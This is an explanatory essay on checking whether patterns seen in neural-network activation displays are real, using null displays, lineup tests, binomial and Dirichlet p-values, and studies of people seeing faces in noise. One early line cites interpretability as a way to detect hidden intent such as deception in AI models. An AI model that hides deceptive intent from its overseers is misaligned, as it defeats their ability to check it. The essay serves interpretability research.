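# Testing whether patterns people see in activation visualizations are real

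## Activation displays and what it means for a pattern to be real

An activation display is any picture, plot or list of examples made from the numbers inside a neural network so that a person can look for patterns in them. Researchers often use these displays in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. A researcher might notice that part of a network becomes active on French text, or that photographs of animals cluster in one corner of a map, and report this as a finding. But people also see patterns where there are none, so a convincing pattern may come from the network, from chance, or from how the display was made.

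To test whether a pattern in a display is real, statisticians make the same kind of display from data with no pattern and see whether anyone can tell the difference. In a lineup, a viewer has to pick the real display out from among several such decoys. Whether a pattern is real matters for AI safety because researchers hope to find inside a network what its outputs don't show. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists identifying hidden intent, such as deception, among the tasks that most need internal evidence.

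### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. All the activations in a layer, listed in order, form a vector.

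Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Here is an invented layer with three, and its activations for four sentences. (A real language model produces a vector for every word or word fragment; the table keeps one per sentence.)

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Bonjour à tous | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
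| The ferry sank | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Rates rose again | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |

The last column introduces a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units. Its score for "Le chat dort" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 3.8. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. Researchers care about directions because many single neurons are what Barez and colleagues call polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent, and *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of latents between 16,384 and 262,144.

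The direction ranks both French sentences above both English ones, which no single neuron in the table does. This is only weak evidence that the direction represents French. There are six ways to choose a top two from four sentences, so a direction with no connection to language would put the French pair on top one time in six. Somebody who tried twenty such directions should expect about three to do so by chance.

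### Four kinds of display

The simplest display is a list of top-activating examples. The researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate one unit, and shows the top results. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if the texts are consistently French, the viewer can label the neuron a detector of French text. They quote one set of instructions that told people to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. Researchers label latents the same way. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a latent that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label mathematics, and one that activates on "freind" and "adress" gets the label typos. People have typically checked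 only around a hundred latents per study by hand, so language models now write most of the labels.

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. Viewers take the result as a picture of what the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that a single image can lead viewers to too narrow a conclusion. One neuron's image suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better label. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture.

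Heatmaps lay colour over an input. Some colour each word of a text by a neuron's activation. Others, called saliency maps, colour each pixel or word by its estimated importance to the network's output, often by calculating how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that a saliency map can indicate which parts of an input influenced the output without revealing how the layers in between used them, and that different saliency methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. So if the map of a cat photograph glows at the ears, a viewer who concludes that the network recognised the cat by its ears is claiming more than the map shows.

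Two-dimensional projections show many activation vectors as points on a flat map. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) took one vector, with perhaps 512 numbers, from each of a million photographs. They laid the vectors out in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close together, then divided the layout into a grid and made a feature visualization for the average vector in each cell. Viewers of such maps read clusters as the network's categories and distance as similarity. They also read paths, such as one on this map that runs from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Carter and colleagues say they drew these paths afterwards, on the flat map, and do not know how the paths run in the original space.

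### Looking as a source of hypotheses

In an early critique, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that a striking graphic gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and that inspecting pictures can turn into a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. Displays of single neurons encourage viewers to assume that the picture is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron has a definite job, and that the neuron is typical of the network. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a text-predicting network, but when others removed it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well.

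Leavitt and Morcos wanted people to keep looking at visualizations, but to turn their impressions into hypotheses that could fail. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is unfalsifiable because nobody has said what would count against it. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is falsifiable but weak, because it doesn't account for how many would turn up by chance. Their strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the information lies in directions across many neurons. If so, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

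The more recent *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also calls for statistical tests in the field but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. This exemption seems right, because a misleading display does little harm if someone tests the hypothesis it suggests before relying on it.

### Four ways a pattern can mislead

Sampling noise can make a neuron appear to respond to a topic when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher lists the five texts that most activate a neuron, sees that three mention water, and labels it a "water neuron". If one text in ten in the whole collection mentions water, a neuron with no connection to topic would have at least three such texts in its top five a little under 1% of the time. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons, about nine would look like water neurons, and a researcher who had not chosen water in advance would have accepted cooking or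 football just as readily. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises the same concern about real findings, many of which rest on small sets of examples, and calls for methods that account for the thousands of neurons people screen. Researchers can address this problem by shuffling the activations among the texts, which breaks any link to topic, and counting how often an equally tidy list appears by chance.

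**The display method can create the pattern.** Suppose a researcher produces a feature visualization with the help of an image generator trained on photographs of animals. The picture shows two eyes in wet fur, so the researcher labels the neuron an animal-face neuron. But the generator puts eyes and fur into nearly everything. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that learned priors of this sort give the most photorealistic images, but that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Removing every constraint doesn't solve the problem, because the image then fills with high-frequency noise.

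Projections have a similar problem. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) includes three maps of the same activations from a language model doing arithmetic. Principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions along which the data vary most, shows only coarse clusters of digits, and those directions account for about 18% of the variance. UMAP and a similar algorithm, t-SNE, both show finer strands as well, which the paper presents as evidence that the strands are not an artifact of one algorithm. This agreement is perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, since both algorithms favour near neighbours and could produce the same artifact. A stronger test is to run the same method, with the same settings, on data known to have no strands.

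**The pattern was already in the input.** A projection of activations for 500 photographs of beaches and 500 of forests may form two clean clumps even if the network has not learned what a beach is. The beach photographs are mostly blue and yellow and the forest ones green, and a network that had learned nothing would still pass some of that difference along. Shuffling would not expose the problem, because the clumps are not due to chance and will come back with every new batch of photographs. The useful comparison is with a randomized network, which has the same architecture but random weights. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) fed noisy geographical coordinates, along with other features and a large number of random ones, into a small untrained network, fitted a simple regression to its activations, and got back a rough map of the world.

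**The pattern is in the trained network, but its label is wrong or it has no effect on the model's behaviour.** A heatmap might show that a neuron in a chat model activates on "poison", "knife" and "explosive" in users' requests, leading a researcher to label it "harmful intent". But the neuron activates just as strongly on the same words in a safety leaflet, so it tracks dangerous objects, and switching it off changes none of the model's refusals. The pattern would still pass all the comparisons above. To catch these problems, the researcher has to test the label on new inputs that could disprove it, and change the activation to measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

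Wrong names are easy to come by. The researchers behind *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that a latent's top-activating texts are often so alike that the label ends up describing their shared wording, so they added five randomly chosen activating texts to the top five. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight latents with auto-interpretability scores above 0.9, which means that a language model given the label could predict very well where the latent activates. Yet newly generated texts meant to activate these latents failed to do so. (For three of the eight, the way the new texts began may be to blame.)

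A pattern can also appear in activations without contributing to a model's answers. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that carry out intermediate steps as hidden vectors instead of written text. Other researchers had interpreted a pattern in these vectors as a search through the branches of a graph. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the mechanism that was supposed to produce it. Removing the hidden steps from a model called Coconut lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, so how much these vectors matter depends on the task.

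Interventions can also mislead. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, erased the direction that a probe had used, but a newly fitted probe could still read the property from what was left. So if behaviour doesn't change after such an erasure, that doesn't show that the network didn't use the information.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the limits of comparing a pattern with chance. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and matched each latent with the next word most over-represented among its activations. They accepted a match if the word was more than four times as common among those activations as usual. This rule rejected all 16 fake latents tested. They then removed strongly matched latents from the model's computation, one at a time.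 This specifically hurt prediction of the matched word in 45% of cases, against 0.5% for control latents with similar activity. The matches therefore carried real information, but for more than half of the matched latents removed, the experiment did not support the stronger claim that the latent helps the model predict that word.

### Counting the mistakes

Comparing a display with chance requires a null hypothesis, which states that the structure in question is absent, for example "this neuron's activation has nothing to do with the topic of the text". It must be precise enough to generate data from. A null display is made from that data by the same procedure as the real display. Different null hypotheses catch different mistakes. Researchers can shuffle the activations to test whether a list could look meaningful by luck, or randomize the network to test whether patterns like the beaches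 and forests appear even with random weights.

Suppose a viewer looks at 1,000 displays, of which 100 contain a real pattern, and says for each whether there is one.

| | Viewer reports a pattern | Viewer reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pattern present | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of pattern-free displays in which the viewer reports a pattern, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Power is the probability of detecting a pattern that is there, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Both would be lower for a more sceptical viewer. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported patterns that are not real, here 90 of 170, or 53%.

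Most of the reported patterns are false, even though this viewer is wrong about only one empty display in ten, because empty displays are much more common than displays with a real pattern. If 500 of the 1,000 displays had contained a real pattern, the same viewer would have reported 400 real patterns and 50 false ones, a false discovery proportion of 11%.

A researcher can measure the false positive rate, since null displays are easy to make, and can estimate power by planting patterns of known strength. The false discovery proportion is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many real patterns there are, which is usually unknown. Even the false positive rate takes a fair number of null displays to measure well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports 16 rejections out of 16, an observed false positive rate of zero. If the trials were independent, a rule with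 a true false positive rate of 17% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

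## How a lineup test works

Statisticians have long had formal tests for numbers, such as the difference between two averages, but not for what a person notices in a picture. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed testing both with the same logic. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea to people who design data visualizations.

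In an ordinary hypothesis test, an analyst reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and works out how it would vary if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the version by Buja and colleagues, a plot replaces the test statistic and a human viewer replaces the test. Null displays, which statisticians usually call null plots, show how the plot would vary if the null hypothesis were true.

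A lineup test works even though nobody can list in advance everything a viewer might notice. Someone looking at a scatterplot might respond to a slope, a curve, two clusters or a stray point. If they see two clusters and then test for two clusters on the same data, the p-value will be misleadingly small, because they would have run a different test if they had seen something else. Buja and colleagues avoid the need for a list by also showing the same viewer null plots, where the viewer is free to notice the same kinds of pattern.

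### Running a lineup

In one example, Buja and colleagues used ratings of American cities to find out whether cities with milder climates have more expensive housing. They plotted housing cost against climate. A lineup for this plot goes as follows.

1. State the null hypothesis. Here it is that a city's housing cost is independent of its climate.
2. Generate 19 null datasets by shuffling the housing costs among the cities. Each has exactly the same climates and the same costs as the real data, but pairs them at random.
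3. Draw all 20 datasets in the same way and put the real plot in a random position among the null plots.
4. Ask an observer who has not seen the real plot to pick the panel that looks most different from the rest.
5. If the observer picks the real plot, reject the null hypothesis with a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

The same method would work for a scatterplot of a neuron's activation against sentence length, with the activations shuffled among the sentences. A lineup has m panels, and m − 1 of them are null. Researchers often choose m = 20 because it gives the conventional threshold of 0.05. More panels would allow a smaller p-value, but people get tired of looking through them.

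A free R package called nullabor automates most of this. *The line-up protocol*, part of nullabor's documentation, describes a function that generates the null datasets, places the real data at random among them and prints its position in encrypted form, so an analyst can take the test before learning which plot shows the real data.

SISBID's *Advanced plots and inference* (2025), a set of course slides, warns that the null hypothesis should follow from the type of plot, not from the structure someone has already seen in it. For example, a scatterplot of two variables suggests the null hypothesis that they are unrelated, whether or not the plot of the real data shows a curve.

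### Why a correct pick has probability 1/m

Suppose climate and housing cost are unrelated. Then the real pairing of the two is just another random pairing, and the 20 datasets are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the real one with any of the others would not change how probable the whole set is. Nothing in the pictures can help the observer find the real data. Even an observer who always picks the panel with the most isolated outlier has a 1/20 chance of being correct, because the real data are equally likely to be in any of the 20 panels.

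This argument holds even if some panels look more interesting than others or the observer is bad at reading plots. But the real panel can differ from the others only in the property being tested, and there are several ways to get this wrong.

An axis label, a different scale or a larger point size can reveal which panel shows the real data. In the experiments described below, the researchers removed axis labels, units, titles and legends.

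**The null data can differ from the real data in some irrelevant way.** Buja and colleagues also hid a histogram of the tips left by 244 dining parties among histograms of data simulated from a normal distribution. If diners tend to round their tips to whole dollars, the real histogram will have spikes and everyone will find it. That is a good reason to reject the normal distribution, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether tips are skewed.

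Analysts can take a lineup test of their own data only once, and only if they have not already looked at the data. After that, they are likely to recognise the real plot even among new null panels, so they need to recruit someone else.

Some null hypotheses leave parameters unspecified. For example, "the points scatter randomly around a straight line" does not give the slope of the line or the amount of scatter. A common solution is the parametric bootstrap, which estimates these parameters from the real data and simulates null datasets using the estimates. The null data then come from a model that is only approximately right, so the probability of 1/m is approximate too. Shuffling avoids this because it reuses the observed values.

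### The Rorschach protocol

In the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test, an administrator shows a viewer null plots and records what the viewer reports seeing. Wickham and colleagues give an example with nine histograms, presented as showing how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. They simulated all nine from a uniform distribution, in which every level of accuracy is equally likely, but it is still easy to read meaning into chance features of the plots. For example, accuracy on task 7 peaks at around 70% and then drops off, and few people are 20–30% accurate on task 5.

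People expect such histograms to be flatter than they are. With ten bars, each would hold 50 people on average, but the count would typically differ from 50 by about 7, so a bar of 43 next to a bar of 57 could easily arise by chance.

The Rorschach protocol estimates a viewer's false positive rate as the share of null plots in which the viewer reports a pattern. The administrator also learns which kinds of pattern the viewer tends to imagine. A lineup provides neither, because the viewer has to pick a panel, and picking panel 12 as the most different of 20 is not the same as reporting a pattern in panel 12 when it appears alone. However, a single-viewer lineup of m panels fixes the rate of false rejections at 1/m whatever the viewer's habits, while the Rorschach protocol only measures the viewer's false positive rate.

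Viewers who know that no plot contains a real pattern may stop taking the task seriously. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest keeping them unsure, for instance by including the plot of the real data with some known probability. Wickham and colleagues compare this to airport scanners, which occasionally show staff a picture of a bag with a weapon in it.

Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, criticise standard lineups for always containing a target. This makes it impossible to measure how well people distinguish a pattern from noise separately from how readily they say they see one. They prefer a design by Reda and Szafir, who gave people lineups of four panels. Half the lineups had no odd one out, and participants could answer that they saw no difference. One participant picked a panel in 36 of the 48 lineups that had an odd one out (a hit rate of 75%) and in 15 of the 48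 that did not (a false alarm rate of 31%).

This seems a good criticism of using lineups to measure people or compare plot designs. It is a weaker criticism of using them as a test, because the 1/m argument holds however readily an observer reports seeing a pattern.

### Adding observers

With one observer and 20 panels, the p-value can never go below 0.05. The remedy is to recruit several observers, or what Wickham and colleagues call a jury instead of a judge. If the null hypothesis is true and K observers choose independently, the number X who pick the real plot follows a binomial distribution, like the number of times a 20-sided die lands on 1 in K throws. The p-value for x correct picks is

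P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, i) × (1/m)^i × (1 − 1/m)^(K − i), summed over i from x to K,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i observers out of K. (Both of the original papers print P(X ≤ k) here, but this must be a slip, because they go on to say that the p-value is 0.05^K when all K observers are right.)

For one observer who picks correctly from 20 panels, the sum has a single term, 1/20, so the p-value is 0.05. For three correct picks out of five, the terms are:

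- exactly three correct: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113
- exactly four correct: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.00003
- all five correct: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.0012, so three correct picks out of five are strong evidence, even though two observers missed the real plot. One correct pick out of five gives a p-value of 0.23, which is almost no evidence.

### When observers share a lineup

The binomial formula assumes that the observers' choices are independent. Showing every observer the same lineup is convenient, but it makes their choices dependent.

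Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and one of the 20 panels happens to contain such an odd-looking point that everybody picks it. There is a one in 20 chance that this panel is the real plot, in which case all five observers will be correct. The formula then gives a p-value of about one in three million for a result that happens one time in 20, so in this extreme case five observers provide no more evidence than one.

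Real observers do sometimes favor the same null panel. Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017), in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, asked 487 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to evaluate lineups of 20 panels. In one lineup, 29 of 65 observers picked the same null panel, and nobody picked the real plot.

They also took a real plot that their model seemed to fit well and put it in five lineups, each with its own 19 null panels and its own group of observers. In the five groups, 0 of 64, 7 of 75, 11 of 76, 0 of 69 and 0 of 60 observers picked the real plot. In total, 18 of 344 picked it, or 5.2%, close to the 5% expected by chance. But if observers chose independently and at random, 11 or more out of 76 would pick the real plot in only about one in 700 lineups.

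The main example in Loy and colleagues' paper uses exam results from 65 schools in inner London. Each panel has one line per school, showing how pupils' exam scores at about 16 rise with their reading scores at 11. They wanted to know whether this relationship is steeper in some schools than in others. In their null model, schools can differ in overall level but all have the same true slope. A model that allows for differences between groups is called a mixed-effects model. Even under the null model, the fitted lines vary in steepness because each school has a limited number of pupils, so a fan of lines in the real plot would, on its own, be weak evidence that the true slopes differ.

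Of 73 observers, 11 picked the real plot. The paper's caption and results table give 10 out of 68, nearly the same share. The binomial formula gives a p-value of 0.00098, but Loy and colleagues report 0.0171, about 17 times as large.

The simulated p-value differs from the binomial one because the simulated observers share a lineup. Each panel gets a random appeal between 0 and 1, and every observer chooses a panel with probability proportional to its appeal. The code behind nullabor's *P-value calculations* does this and reports both values side by side.

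VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, use a more flexible model. They draw the panels' chances of being picked from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of m probabilities that add up to 1. A parameter called α controls how uneven these are. If α is very large, every panel has a probability close to 1/m, and we are back to the binomial formula. If α is small, one or two panels get most of the picks. Averaging over all the possible sets of probabilities gives a formula that Loy (2018), in *A Discussion of Visual Inference*, sets out:

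P(X = x) = C(K, x) × B(x + α, K − x + (m − 1)α) / B(α, (m − 1)α)

Here B is the beta function, which any statistics software can calculate. As before, the p-value is the sum of these probabilities from x up to K.

The table gives the p-value for 11 correct picks out of 73 under different assumptions. The middle column shows how often two observers would pick the same panel if the null hypothesis were true.

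| Assumption about the panels | Two observers agree | p-value for 11 of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally appealing (binomial) | 5% | 0.00098 |
| Appeal spread evenly between 0 and 1 (Loy and colleagues) | about 7% | 0.0171 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 10% | 0.066 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 37% | 0.11 |

The same 11 picks are strong evidence in the first row but weak evidence in the last. Loy and colleagues' assumption looks too mild for at least some kinds of plot. It implies that even the most appealing panel in a lineup would get only about a tenth of the picks on average, but one of their own null panels got 29 out of 65.

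Researchers need to measure how unevenly people choose among null panels for the kind of plot they are using. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) did this using 720 evaluations of 36 lineups that contained only null panels. The documentation for the R package vinference suggests another option, which is to estimate α from the null panels that people pick in ordinary lineups.

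Showing each observer a fresh set of null panels also helps, because no single null panel can then mislead everyone. The observers still aren't fully independent, because they all see the same real plot, and if it looks odd by chance, many of them will pick it. nullabor's *P-value calculations* therefore treats this as a separate case, between observers who share a whole lineup and observers who each see different data and different null panels.

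More than one lineup supports the conclusion about London schools. Loy and colleagues put the same real plot among four other sets of null panels, and observers picked it 7 times out of 65, 8 out of 61, 13 out of 61 and 6 out of 66, all above the 5% expected by chance. The combined p-value for the five lineups was 0.0022, under the same mild assumption about appeal. The slopes also differed in a conventional statistical test, with a p-value below 0.0001.

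### What a result means

If observers pick the real plot more often than they would by chance, that is evidence that the real data differ from the null data in some visible way. The picks alone do not identify the difference, so Loy and colleagues also asked observers to explain their choice.

Observers may pick out the real data because of a feature the researcher wasn't testing. In one experiment, Loy and colleagues used measurements from 20 dialyzers, the filters used to clean patients' blood, to test whether the errors were equally variable from one device to another. With box plots, 23 of 61 observers found the real data. But Loy and colleagues suspected that unequal variability was not the main cause. Their null data came from a normal distribution, which produces few outliers, and the real data may have stood out because it had more of them. If so, anyone who took the result as proof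 of unequal variability would have rejected the null hypothesis for the wrong reason. Similarly, a map of activations might stand out from null maps because of one dense clump, and the researcher might mistake this for evidence of a ring.

A lineup also doesn't estimate how large or important a pattern is. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026), a paper on showing uncertainty in graphics, treats the lineup as the visual counterpart of a hypothesis test, and treats plots that display uncertainty as the counterpart of confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes.

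The p-value is also not the probability that the pattern is false. If real patterns are rare, many rejections at the 0.05 level will be mistakes, as in the earlier example with 1,000 displays.

If observers fail to find the real plot, the pattern may still be present. Wickham and colleagues compare this to a police lineup, in which a witness's failure to pick out the suspect is not evidence of innocence. How strongly a failure counts against the pattern depends on the test's power.

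### What power depends on

The power of a lineup is the probability that enough observers will pick the real plot to reject the null hypothesis. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) models each observer's probability of picking the real plot as depending on the strength of the pattern and the observer's visual ability. Suppose this probability is 40% for everyone. With one observer, the power is 40%. With five independent observers, two correct picks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and the power rises to 66%.

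The design of the plot can matter more than the number of observers. Loy and colleagues also drew the dialyzer data as dot plots, and this time only one of 71 observers found the real plot. Across all five sets of null panels, observers picked the real plot 147 times out of 324 with box plots but only 11 times out of 330 with dot plots, so a researcher who used only dot plots would have seen no sign of a problem.

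The result of a lineup test also depends on which null panels happen to be drawn. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) lists as a weakness of the protocol that observers can compare the real plot with only a finite number of null plots. In one test, Loy and colleagues planted a departure from the normal distribution in the "real" plot and showed it among five different sets of null panels. In one lineup 48 of 75 observers found it, and in another none of 59 did. They recommend using several sets of null panels.

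Loy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with training in mathematical reasoning did significantly better at lineup tests, while demographic differences had little practical effect. I expect familiarity with the type of plot matters too. In the test with the planted departure, each panel had a reference line, and some people chose a panel because its points lay closest to the line, even though a poor fit was the sign of a problem.

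The wording of the question can also affect which plot people pick. Loy and colleagues asked which plot was the most different, so as not to direct anyone to a particular feature. A more specific question, such as "Which panel has the clearest clusters?", would probably help observers find clusters but make them more likely to miss anything else. Such a question is valid if the researcher chooses it before seeing the real plot. But if the researcher asks about clusters after noticing them in the real plot, observers will pick that plot more than one time in m even if the clusters are due to chance, and the p-value will be too small.

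## How often people report patterns in noise

Without a lineup, a researcher usually looks at a single display and decides whether it shows a pattern. The false positive rate then depends on the researcher and what they expect to see.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a viewer can tell a pattern from noise and how willing they are to say they see one. In its simplest version, each display gives the viewer a weaker or stronger impression of a pattern. Displays with a real pattern give stronger impressions on average, but the ranges overlap because noise sometimes looks patterned and real patterns are sometimes faint. The viewer says "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than their personal threshold.

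The hit rate is another name for power, and the false-alarm rate is another name for the false positive rate. Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Flowers in the Attic*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression from a patterned display and the average impression from a pattern-free one. If d′ is 0, the viewer can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, is the viewer's threshold, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means that the viewer leans towards "no", and a negative c means that they lean towards "yes". (The formulas assume that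 both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread.)

Suppose two viewers each look at 100 displays with a pattern and 100 without.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager viewer | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cautious viewer | 31 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The eager viewer has about seven times as many false alarms as the cautious viewer, but both are equally good at telling patterns from noise. Counting only hits would make the eager viewer look better, while showing both viewers only null displays, as in the Rorschach protocol, would favor the cautious one.

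### Looking for faces that aren't there

Psychologists have measured false-alarm rates by asking people to find faces in random noise. Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, tested nine people in a brain scanner. Training began with real faces under increasing noise, mixed with images of pure noise, and ended with pure noise only. Participants then saw 480 images of pure noise for 0.6 seconds each. The researchers told them that half the images contained a face. On average, participants reported a face in 23.5% of the images, with individual rates from 9.2% to 44.0%.

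It's not clear that all of these participants saw faces. In four of them, the brain areas that respond to real faces were more active when they reported a face than when they didn't. The other five showed no such difference, even at a lenient statistical threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that some people were giving the answers the experiment seemed to call for. This is a reasonable worry, though they proposed it after seeing the data and the sample of nine is very small. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* gives it some support, reporting that people's general responsiveness to suggestion accounted for much of the variation in experiences such as a tingling scalp, though not in classic visual illusions.

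A report of a pattern in noise is a false positive whether the person believed they saw the pattern or reported it to please the experimenter. But the reason matters for predicting how often the same person would report patterns when working alone.

Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, found a much lower rate with a similar task. They asked 82 adults to look for faces in one part of the experiment and letters in another. Each part began with easy targets, moved on to hard ones, and ended with 40 images of pure noise. On the noise images, the average false-alarm rate was 10%, and 30% of the participants had no false alarms.

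This surprised Lhotka and colleagues, because they had used the same images as a 2014 study by Liu and colleagues, which found rates of 34% for faces and 38% for letters. Liu and colleagues had told people that half the images in the hardest block would contain a target. Lhotka and colleagues said only that the targets would be very hard to detect, because they didn't want people to feel pressure to report things they hadn't seen. This difference in instructions may well explain much of the drop, but Lhotka and colleagues also showed each image for less time, and they mention the monitor and the surroundings as other possible causes.

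### Expected and actual frequency

Cropper and colleagues changed how often a target appeared without changing how often people expected one. Participants looked for faces in one block of 256 images and for orchids in another. Each image appeared for 0.18 seconds to the left or right of a central cross. In the first experiment, with 26 students, half the images contained a target. In the second, with 29 different students, only a quarter did, but the instructions were the same and the students still expected half.

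The number of false alarms did not change as the researchers had expected. They report average d′ and c instead of raw rates, but we can estimate the rates roughly by putting those averages back into the formulas. The false-alarm rate comes out at about 32% in the first experiment and 34% in the second, with hit rates of about 52% and 55%.

The same behavior led to a much larger share of false reports in the second experiment, because fewer images contained a target. At those rates, about 38% of the reported targets would be false when half the images contain a target, and about 65% when a quarter do. The students couldn't notice this because they got no feedback after a few practice trials.

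Expectations seem to affect the number of false alarms. In an earlier experiment, the same research group kept the true share of targets at half and varied the share people expected. People who expected more than half had more false alarms.

| Experiment | What participants expected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Half the images contain a target | 34% (faces), 38% (letters) |
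| Zimmermann and colleagues | Half the images contain a face | 23.5% |
| Lhotka and colleagues | Targets are very hard to detect, share not stated | 10% |
| Cropper and colleagues, half with a target | Half the images contain a target | about 32% |
| Cropper and colleagues, a quarter with a target | Half the images contain a target | about 34% |

The images, viewing times and training all differed, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the only group that didn't expect a particular share of targets had by far the lowest rate.

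Telling people to search for a pattern may have a similar effect. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) asked 264 people to rate sequences of ten random coin tosses from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined), and the average rating was 2.82. One sequence was HHHTTTTTHH. A run of five or more identical results occurs in about 22% of all sequences of ten fair tosses, though it may look suspicious. In a second study, they told some people to use their intuition to find a pattern in each sequence, and told others that the sequences were random. They report that the instruction to search affected people's belief in conspiracies and the supernatural indirectly, through the patterns they perceived.

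### Differences between people

Knowing in advance who is likely to report too many patterns would be useful. Stuke, Kress and colleagues (2021), in *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, showed 39 people 100 noisy images, 40 of which contained a face, and estimated how ready each person was to see one. This readiness correlated at 0.50 with scores on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences in everyday life.

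Other results are weaker. In Cropper and colleagues' first experiment, students who reported more unusual experiences also had a lower criterion for faces (a correlation of −0.56), but in the second the correlation was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Lhotka and colleagues found no significant correlation, though there were so few false alarms that they could easily have missed a correlation. They cite a study of more than 1,000 people that found a correlation of only 0.14 between hallucinatory experiences and false alarms. I trust the large study most, and a correlation of 0.14 is far too weak to predict which researchers will over-report, so it's better to measure each person's false-alarm rate directly.

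### The dispute over lack of control

In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) claimed that people see more patterns when they feel they lack control. If that is right, a researcher's false-alarm rate could change with their circumstances, even if the display and instructions stay the same.

In one of a study's six experiments, some participants got random feedback on a task, which was meant to make them feel that they had no control, and others got no feedback. Everyone then looked at 24 grainy pictures, 12 of which the researchers had edited to remove the hidden object. People given random feedback saw an object in an average of 5.16 of the 12 edited pictures, compared with 3.47 for the others (p = 0.09). The researchers acknowledged that traces of the objects might have survived the editing.

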